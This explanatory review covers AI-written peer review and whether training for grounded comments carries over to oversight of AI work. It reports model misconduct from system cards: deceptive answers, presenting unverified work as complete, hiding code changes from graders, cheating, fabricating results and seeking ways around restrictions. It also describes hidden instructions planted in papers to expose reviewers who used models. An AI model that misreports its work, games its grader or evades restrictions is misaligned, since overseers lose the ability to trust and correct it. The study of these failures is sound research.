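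Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The software pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Someone could have written the original question without opening the paper, but the revised one takes account of what the paper contains, so in this case the feedback probably made the comment more grounded. Such cases were rare, because the researchers let the software flag a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage. Most of the feedback was about vagueness.

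### One AI review for every paper

A year later, the organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had a model review the papers themselves. All 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review along with at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system finished in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer.

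The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it.

Authors and committee members could then rate both kinds of review by scoring their agreement with nine statements from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of the nine, including the first five in this table.

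| The review... | AI compared with human, in points |
|---|---|
| identifies technical errors | 0.67 better |
| raises points not considered before | 0.61 better |
| suggests improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| suggests improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| is thorough | 0.48 better |
| overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| contains technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
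| makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The survey received 5,834 responses, but only 575 came from authors rating an AI review, or about one for every 40 papers. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which review was the AI's. Authors also viewed the AI reviews more favourably than committee members did.

Committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Nearly half (46.6 percent) agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

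In written comments, people most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow grasp of the field, and some mentioned misread equations and tables.

These complaints are weak evidence about whether the comments were grounded in the paper. Even a comment that misreads a table is based on that table, and nitpicking often depends on the text too, since finding a typo requires reading the page it is on. Poor judgement of significance could come from a model that processed every page but doesn't know the field, or from one that relied on the abstract.

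Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year, which gave better evidence than the live conference that the reviews depended on the papers' content. The full system identified 63.9 percent of the errors, compared with 42.9 percent for a single prompt. The stage that assessed significance caught 53 percent of the significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45 percent. The system therefore detected some errors and then omitted them, which a survey of authors could not have revealed.

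### The dispute over which reviews are better

King and Worthington (October 2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat strong human reviews on every measure they could construct. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated their rapidPeer review as high or very high quality.

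Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a tailored prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared these reviews with 134 human reviews, overall and in seven areas such as methods and sources. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

King and Worthington show in their main figure that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the area. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors didn't know one review in each pair came from a model, and that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

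In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) asked biologists to compare an AI review of their manuscript with the human reviews they had already received. The 109 who gave ratings preferred the human reviews on five of seven qualities, including insight and use of evidence, and rated the two kinds about equal on clarity and politeness.

That comparison put the AI at a disadvantage. The authors knew which review was which, and they compared one AI report with the combined reports of about three people. The tool was also an early version. Two of the three researchers had founded the company that makes the tool, so the result went against their commercial interest. The third manages the platform that supplied the human reviews.

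Smaller comparisons also disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors who didn't know the source of each review rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

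The computational biologist Heng Li objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that the former editors in King and Worthington's study couldn't judge scientific depth, because they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. This is a serious problem for grounding. An editor who hasn't studied the knee-pain report can see that an objection to the dropouts is clear and specific, but not that the table on page 22 makes it the most important point in the review.

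GPT-5.5 also made its overall rankings from the two reviews alone. Older model judges working this way had preferred reviews written from the abstract. King and Worthington partly addressed this problem by giving GPT-5.5 the manuscript as well. Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

Li also objects to having one model judge another and cites Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, as evidence that models make similar judgments. This evidence is indirect because the study tested models that review papers rather than models that judge reviews. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. When a GPT model rewrote papers without adding research, the scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. The rise tended to be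 larger when the reviewer was also a GPT model.

Baumann and colleagues also found that a model's reviews of different papers resemble each other. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for human reviews, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Some of this gap must come from style, since one model wrote all the GPT-5.1 reviews and many people wrote the human ones. Among real ICLR 2026 reviews, where the AI-written ones came from many users, the averages were 0.49 for AI and 0.47 for humans. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in under 1 percent. But a question that begins with that phrase may still be about something particular to the paper.

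To guard against favouritism, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company and had a model rewrite the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead. Rewriting removes differences in style, but not in which points the reviewers chose to make. If models tend to favour the same points, GPT-5.5 could still prefer Claude's reviews for that reason, though the editors' votes make this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

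*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists further criticisms of the study. The papers were almost all quantitative, a model drew up the areas of comparison and nobody checked them against a human list, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. Erz still praises the study's many checks and considers models excellent at finding problems in drafts.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) predates Li's point about depth but is the best response to it. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield and judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on all three criteria combined, compared with 48.2 percent for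 the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

That lead may partly reflect the instructions. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Reviewers who submit only their strongest points will usually have a higher share of good ones. The models also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human. One of the three main causes was losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files, which is close to the failure that grounding tests are meant to detect.

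So experts who know the subject can also prefer AI criticisms, and Li's objection doesn't overturn King and Worthington's result. But a preference for the AI review doesn't show how much of the paper the model used. Claude had the full manuscript both times it reviewed King and Worthington's papers. A removal test would show the same judges a third review, written from the abstract alone. If they also preferred that review to the human one, their preference wouldn't be evidence that the model had read the full paper. The low rate of incorrect claims can't replace this test, because a cautious reviewer who has seen only the abstract can avoid claims that might be wrong.

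Li also complains that nobody has studied AI reviews in an ordinary journal cycle, where authors must answer every point. AAAI-26 didn't require this. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points, which is a nuisance even when replies are optional and would take days to answer in full. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, that randomly assigns reviewers to work without a model, with open-ended help from one, or with structured help. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The experiment will give better evidence about AI assistance, but not about the burden on authors.

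### Instructions hidden in the papers

The organisers of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, hid text in the PDF of every submitted paper. A person wouldn't see this text, but a model would process it. It told the model to include two particular phrases in its review.

The organisers explain the method in their statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Other reviewers worked under a permissive policy that allowed them to give the paper to a model that met the privacy conditions in ICML's *LLM Policy*.

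The search found 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 percent of all reviews, and a person checked each one. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers. They estimate the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

The hidden text is, in a narrow sense, a counterfactual edit, because different phrases in the PDF would have produced different phrases in the review. This shows that the review depends on one line of the file, which has nothing to do with the research. A model could copy the two phrases into stock remarks that would fit any paper. A reviewer could also have studied the paper closely, written careful notes and given them to a model with the PDF for polishing. That review would contain the phrases too, and its comments could be thoroughly grounded in the paper. Agarwal and colleagues state that they aren't judging the quality of the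 flagged reviews.

The absence of the phrases proves even less. Most of the models the organisers tried followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time, but not always, and a reviewer who knew about the instructions could delete the phrases. The method was public for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught only the most careless reviewers.

The organisers of NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in papers, and some reviewers objected. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that one of them, Sören Auer, first saw the hidden text after converting a PDF to Word. Auer assumed that the paper's authors had planted it and rejected the paper, but reversed the decision after finding the same thing in a second paper. Auer argues that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort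 at ICML, says that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

Organisers could learn a little more about what the model read by hiding a different phrase every few pages and checking which ones appear in the review. If only the phrase from page 1 appears, that would suggest that the rest of the file never reached the model, or that the model dropped the later instructions. If all of them appear, the whole file entered the context, but the review's comments might still come entirely from the abstract.

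## Whether training for grounded comments carries over to oversight

Oversight means checking the work of a person or an AI system on behalf of people who can't check all of it themselves. Other readers of a research paper, including its authors, can correct a poor comment on it, but when a model comments on an AI agent's work, people may read only the comment.

Suppose agents write 100 reports for a company, and 10 of them contain a serious error. A manager who reads 20 reports at random, and spots every error in them, finds two on average. The company then buys a checking model whose comments barely depend on the reports. It approves 95 percent of the sound reports and 90 percent of the flawed ones, so an approved report still has a 9.5 percent chance of containing a serious error. If the manager now reads only the rejected reports, she finds one error instead of two, so relying on this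 checker can be worse than having none. With a checker that approved only 30 percent of the flawed reports, she would find seven.

Leading models do sometimes give approval of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, the model reported that a new software release was healthy without checking it sufficiently. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model, mainly for safety.)

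### How graders can reward empty comments

Late in training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If it doesn't check comments against the document, the training doesn't reward close reading. GPT-4o, acting as a judge for Xu and colleagues, preferred reviews written from an abstract to human reviews of the full paper. A model trained with that judge as its grader would learn to write more reviews like those written from an abstract.

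Length can also raise a score. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, uses a checklist for each question, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the items. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of eight models, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. After OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, GPT-5.1 drops to 50.9, the lowest of the eight. These are test scores, but a checklist used as a training reward would create the same incentive to write longer answers. A reviewer could satisfy a checklist for paper reviews by writing a sentence each about sample size, limitations, clarity and earlier work.

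Developers can train against flattery. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5. Such training should make a checker less likely to praise bad work. But a model can replace its praise of the knee-pain report with a stock complaint about sample size without reading page 22.

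### Rewarding a model for admitting that something is missing

A checker that hasn't received the evidence should say so. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool or made it return errors. Others lacked something the request depended on, such as an image.

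OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3, on four tests. For one of them, OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts.

| Failures (%) | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers about missing charts | 87 | 9 | 90% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools fail | 61 | 11 | 82% |
| Deceptive reports on coding tasks | 47 | 17 | 64% |
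| Not declining questions that it should decline | 56 | 47 | 16% |

The last row comes from AbstentionBench, which contains questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI reports that the two models correctly declined 44 and 53 percent of them, and the table shows the remainder.

The largest improvements were on tests that closely resemble the training. Removing charts from CharXiv is much like removing images from training requests, so the fall from 87 to 9 percent is weak evidence that the model learned to notice missing information in general. AbstentionBench includes many other reasons not to answer, and the improvement there was small. The two models also differ in other ways besides this training, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of any improvement the training caused.

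Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 for *Mirage*, but the average across all their models can't be compared with OpenAI's 9 percent. GPT-5 identified kidney tissue on a slide it never received. OpenAI says developers who use GPT-5 through its API get the thinking model, so this was probably the version OpenAI had trained to admit when input is missing. One answer can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that the training didn't eliminate these failures.

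The improvement also proved fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, released four months later, with largely the same approach to safety. It compares the thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

| Deception rate (%) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Missing charts, strict answer format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing charts, looser format | 34.1 | 54.0 |
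| Failing browsing tools | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Coding tasks | 17.6 | 25.6 |

For the missing charts, OpenAI counted any attempt to answer as a failure. The GPT-5 figure of 9 percent counted only answers classified as deceptive, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can be compared, and GPT-5.2 did much worse. OpenAI attributes part of the decline to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed even when it had nothing to base the integer on. Usman found the same pattern with required form fields. But the failure rate also rose by 20 percentage points with a looser format, so strict instructions can't be the whole explanation.

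Meanwhile, deception in real use fell by almost four-fifths. A company that looked only at real use would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was more honest, and overall it may have been. Few users ask about charts they haven't supplied, so that failure hardly affects the average, but it matters a lot to someone whose upload has failed.

A model can also get worse at asking for missing information while its broader score improves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.6 percent on one part of HealthBench, up from 94.5 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often, which OpenAI identifies as a weakness when information may be missing.

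The latest results are better, at least for tools. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a task that normally requires a web search but makes the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-5.6 Sol also misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often. These ratios show clear progress, but not how common the failures still are.

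A good test of this training would use kinds of missing material that the developer hadn't trained on. Anthropic's system card describes two sets of 500 requests that offer a suitable variety. Requests in the first set refer to things that aren't there, such as an attachment that the user names but doesn't attach, an unfilled slot in a template, or an earlier conversation that never took place. Requests in the second ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it any tool to do so. A developer could, for example, train on missing attachments and test on missing conversations.

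A model that passed all of these tests would have learned only to say when it can't check something. But in most oversight, the evidence is available and the checker has to find the problem in it.

### Learning from authors' replies

*GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) turns authors' replies to their reviewers into training data for a reviewing model, since the replies show which comments were useful. The team collected nearly 19,000 ICLR papers with their reviews and used GPT-4.1 to split each discussion into single comments and the authors' replies. A comment counted as successful if the authors agreed with it and promised to act on it, in a revision or in future work.

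The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful comments on about 6,000 papers. Then they showed it pairs of reviews and adjusted it to make the better review in each pair more likely, a method called direct preference optimisation. In some pairs, the worse review contained more comments that the papers' authors had rejected. In others, it contained successful comments that GPT-5 mini had deliberately made generic, vague, inaccurate, unimportant or unkind.

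The contrast with the generic versions comes closest to training for grounded comments. GPT-5 mini made these versions by removing every detail of the paper from a comment, so that it could apply to any paper in the field. This contrast was also the weakest of the five. When Mun and colleagues had a model identify how each comment had been spoiled, it recognised only 62.5 percent of the generic ones, compared with at least 94.5 percent of the others.

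The model that spoiled the comments and the model that checked them were given only the paper's title and abstract. They could check whether a comment mentioned details, but not whether the details were right or affected the argument. A model trained on such pairs could learn to pad a stock request with details from the paper, and the pairs with inaccurate comments wouldn't discourage this as long as the details were correct.

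To find out whether people noticed a difference, Mun and colleagues asked 13 authors to rate comments on their own papers.

| | Qwen3-8B | After GoodPoint training | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that authors considered valid | 41.5% | 58.1% | 72.3% |
| Comments that authors would act on | 32.3% | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Specificity (out of 5) | 2.89 | 3.50 | 4.42 |
| Helpfulness (out of 5) | 2.25 | 2.77 | 3.40 |

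The gains in specificity and helpfulness were statistically significant. The gains in validity and in comments that authors would act on could be due to chance, since each model contributed only 62 to 65 comments. The clearest result is therefore that the people who knew the papers best found the comments more specific after training. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no GoodPoint training, still did better than the trained model on all four measures.

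After the imitation stage, the model produced about four comments per paper instead of 21, and the share matching points that several human reviewers had agreed on doubled from 6.9 to 13.8 percent, slightly higher than GPT-5.2's 13.0 percent. But its successful comments that human reviewers hadn't made were concentrated in requests for experiments on more datasets. GPT-4 overused the same request in the study by Liang and colleagues, and authors can easily agree to it whether or not the reviewer has read the paper. The preference stage produced a wider range, including questions about theory and efficiency.

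Mun and colleagues also counted how often authors answered a comment by pointing to something already in the paper, which is a fairly direct sign that the reviewer read the paper poorly. Authors did this for about 3 percent of human reviewers' comments and considerably more often for the models' comments.

Using authors as graders creates a further problem for oversight. Authors want their papers accepted, and Mun and colleagues acknowledge that this affects how authors reply. They may agree to fix a typo but dispute an objection that would sink the paper. In the knee-pain trial, the authors have a strong incentive to dispute criticism about the dropouts, so a model rewarded for their agreement would learn not to mention them. An overseer needs to raise such objections, so the party whose work is being checked shouldn't decide which comments earn a reward.

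### Rewarding the right evidence

Removing text can provide a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used this idea to train a model to cite better. The model writes a statement and cites some sentences from the document. The software then calculates how probable the same statement is under two conditions:

reward = log P(statement given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement given everything else)

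The first term is high if the cited sentences are enough to support the statement, and the second is low if the model needs them. In the four-sentence version of the knee-pain report, B and C together support the statement that the analysis leaves out nearly half the patients who took the tablet, while A and D are irrelevant.

| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
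|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.25% | 50% | −5.3 |
| C | 11.9% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| B and C | 50% | 0.25% | 5.3 |
| All four | 50% | 0.25% | 5.3 |

Citing the two relevant sentences scores far higher than citing only one, but citing the entire report scores just as high as citing the two, because the formula doesn't penalise irrelevant sentences. Chuang and colleagues therefore discarded most citations longer than 384 tokens.

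For training, the model produced up to ten alternative citations for each statement, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the better-cited answer in pairs that had the same statements but different citations. The better citations tended to be longer, so the model might have learned only to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the worse citations when those were shorter.

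On a benchmark of long documents, the F1 score for citations rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after this training. It reached 79.1 when the trained model also picked the best of ten citations each time. The average citation still grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens, so the precautions didn't entirely stop the model from citing longer passages.

This training improves the link between a statement and its evidence, but it doesn't teach the model to make better statements, because both answers in each pair make the same ones. A reviewer trained this way might cite exactly the right sentence to support "The trial had 240 patients" and still fail to mention the patients who dropped out.

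The reward could be adapted to comments by comparing a comment's probability given the full document with its probability given only the abstract. That would favour comments that depend on the body, but it would also favour copying. A long sentence copied from page 14 is very probable when page 14 is in the context and very improbable otherwise, so it would score higher than almost any original criticism. A misreading can also score well. If a model swaps the table's two columns and writes that 58 patients left the placebo group, that mistake is more probable with the table in the context than without it. A developer would need a second reward for comments that are correct and worth making.

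Other training aims at faithfulness to the context, such as by changing a fact in a document and rewarding answers that follow the changed version. This suits a system that answers questions about a staff manual, but a checker has to know what the document says without assuming it is true. If the knee-pain report claims that its analysis included everyone, a good checker compares that claim with the table instead of just repeating it, as a faithful summariser would. Sutradhar and Roger's small model, trained on documents full of false facts, began stating new false facts from its prompt as if they were its own knowledge. Training of that kind could make a model less likely to question a document, even if it makes more use of it.

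### Training models to check

Developers can also directly train a model to find errors. In the simplest version, people insert bugs into working code and record them, and the developer rewards the model for comments that identify those bugs. The grader checks each comment against the record, so a fluent comment that misses the bug gets no reward. The same method works for any document in which someone can plant a convincing error.

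A fair test of whether the training carries over to oversight would include natural errors, found by experts, in kinds of work the critic hadn't seen in training, including documents other than code. Planted errors can leave traces, such as the awkward joins in the study by Teo and colleagues, and a critic rewarded for finding planted errors could learn to look for those traces instead of the errors themselves.

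Self-critique, in which a model comments on its own answer, is easier to set up because the model's own mistakes provide the errors to find. But the model may miss an error for the same reason it made it, or detect a problem and not report it. OpenAI examined cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misreported its work and its written reasoning didn't reveal this. The model detected that its tools weren't working and sometimes planned to say so, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete.

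Anthropic (2026) ran a test that resembles oversight more closely than most. In some training exercises, Claude models had hidden changes to code from the automated system that graded them. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of these sessions and asked it to summarise the work. Anthropic did not mention the hidden changes in its request, but the model reported them 96.2 percent of the time. As in a test with planted errors, the request was open-ended and the record contained a known problem. However, the summary was supposed to cover the model's own work, so the test measures willingness to confess as well as skill at finding problems. Hiding changes from a grader is also much easier to notice than a mistaken calculation.

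Debate is another way to get useful criticism. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a document, and a judge who hasn't read it decides between them. Software compares every quotation with the document and marks those that match. Suppose the judge must decide whether the knee-pain trial supports its claim of success. One model quotes the abstract's statement that pain fell significantly more with the tablet. The quotation is genuine, but misleading on its own. The other model can win by quoting page 9 and the table on page 22.

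In the debate, the checking software stops either model from inventing text, and each model has a reason to supply whatever its opponent left out. If judges do better after such a debate, the improvement is partly due to the software and the opponent, so it wouldn't show that either model would mention the dropouts when commenting alone. A study of transfer has to separate their effects from what the model learned.

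### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The best argument for transfer is that many oversight failures begin when the overseer doesn't read the evidence. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents rarely reported a planted error unless all the evidence for it was in their context. At the rates in that study, an agent that gathered all the evidence for half the errors would report about 42 percent of all the errors. Training that made it open every relevant file could nearly double that share, even if it got no better at judging what it reads.

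Models also seem able to check more than they usually do. Zubeldia and colleagues more than doubled the share of machine-learning errors that Claude Opus 4.7 found when running as an agent, just by giving it longer instructions. If training on comments taught a model to consult the text before making a claim, the same habit might help it check contracts, code or another agent's log.

There is some evidence that training can improve a model's behavior in situations it wasn't trained on. In one test, which OpenAI built after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, the model encounters a restriction while working, such as being denied access, and should respect it. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. But the test measures obedience to restrictions, not reading, and Astra differs from Sol in many ways, which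 could also explain the gap.

Training for grounded comments may not carry over to oversight, mainly because checking combines several skills that don't always improve together. Roig found that models equally good at finding facts could differ greatly in how often they invented them. Anthropic found a similar split when it tested models on factual questions without documents or tools. Claude Mythos 5 outscored Claude Opus 4.8 because it knew more answers, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of the four tests because it declined more often when unsure. Opus 4.8 was also better at rejecting questions based on a false premise, while Mythos 5 was better at solving science and mathematics problems when users proposed a wrong answer.

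Honesty doesn't seem to be a single skill either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, but it gave in more often when pressed to say something it believed was false. OpenAI reran the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5. But in coding work inside the company, Sol more often took actions that a user would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had simply been given the expected answer.

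Recognising a flaw may also require knowledge that careful reading doesn't supply. A reviewer can quote page 9 and page 22 accurately without knowing that leaving out dropouts can bias a trial. In Zubeldia's study, small models fine-tuned on peer reviews missed nearly all the planted errors, and purpose-built reviewers did no better with broken reasoning in the study by Dycke and Gurevych. Practice at writing reviews wasn't enough for these models, though stronger ones might benefit more from the same training.

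Transfer therefore seems most likely when a checker fails because it didn't look at the work, and least likely when it looked but missed the problem. GoodPoint, the study here that comes closest to training for grounded comments, tests only the comments, not whether its model became better at checking an agent's work.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

Researchers could train several copies of the same model on the same research papers for the same number of steps, changing only the reward.

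The first copy, the grounded model, would be rewarded when its comments change in response to counterfactual edits but not neutral ones, and when it points out that a passage or the whole paper is missing. The second copy, the tone model, would be rewarded when a grader that sees only the comment judges it clear, constructive and thorough. This copy would show how much any practice at commenting helps. A third copy would train directly on finding planted errors, to show what performance is achievable, and a fourth would get no further training.

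All four would then check work of a different kind, such as code changes, financial analyses and agents' reports with their logs. Models from other developers would produce this work, so the checkers couldn't rely on recognising their own style. The researchers would plant an error in half the items and have experts confirm that each error matters. Some errors should be detectable from a single passage, and others only by comparing distant passages. A separate set with natural errors would show whether the results depend on the errors being planted.

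Length and style need strict control. Each checker could make at most five comments, totaling no more than 300 words. Another model would rewrite all the comments in one plain style before grading, and the graders would check that the rewriting hadn't changed what the comments meant. Graders would use the answer key and wouldn't know which model wrote which comments. They would also count false complaints about sound work, since a model can catch more errors just by objecting to everything.

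These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Model | Errors found in papers | Errors found in agents' work | Sound work wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| Tone model | 42% | 36% | 10% |
| Grounded model, no transfer | 60% | 37% | 10% |
| Grounded model, transfer | 60% | 48% | 10% |
| Grounded model, unclear | 60% | 48% | 24% |

Transfer would mean that the grounded model finds clearly more errors than the tone model in kinds of work neither was trained on, without criticizing sound work more often. In the last row, the grounded model finds more errors but also criticizes far more often, so it may only have become more critical overall. If the tone model improved just as much, the cause would probably be practice at commenting, and the reward for grounding would have added nothing.

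If training raised the share of errors found from 50 to 60 percent, a test would need roughly 390 flawed items per model to have an 80 percent chance of showing a significant difference. Giving every model the same items would usually reduce that number. The researchers should also repeat each training run several times with different random seeds, because a single run might turn out well or badly by luck.

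To help explain the result, the researchers could record which files each checker opened, then repeat the test with all the evidence for each error in the context. If the grounded model's lead disappears when every checker has the evidence, the model had learned to look in more places. If the lead remains, the model had also become better at connecting the evidence or recognising what was wrong.

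The second measurement is whether the checker improves the decisions of people who rely on it. Reviewers would have ten minutes per item to decide whether to accept the work, some with a model's comments and others without any. A checker could find more errors without improving these decisions, for instance if reviewers ignored its correct objections or trusted its approvals too much. The group without comments is needed to show whether having the checker is better than having none.
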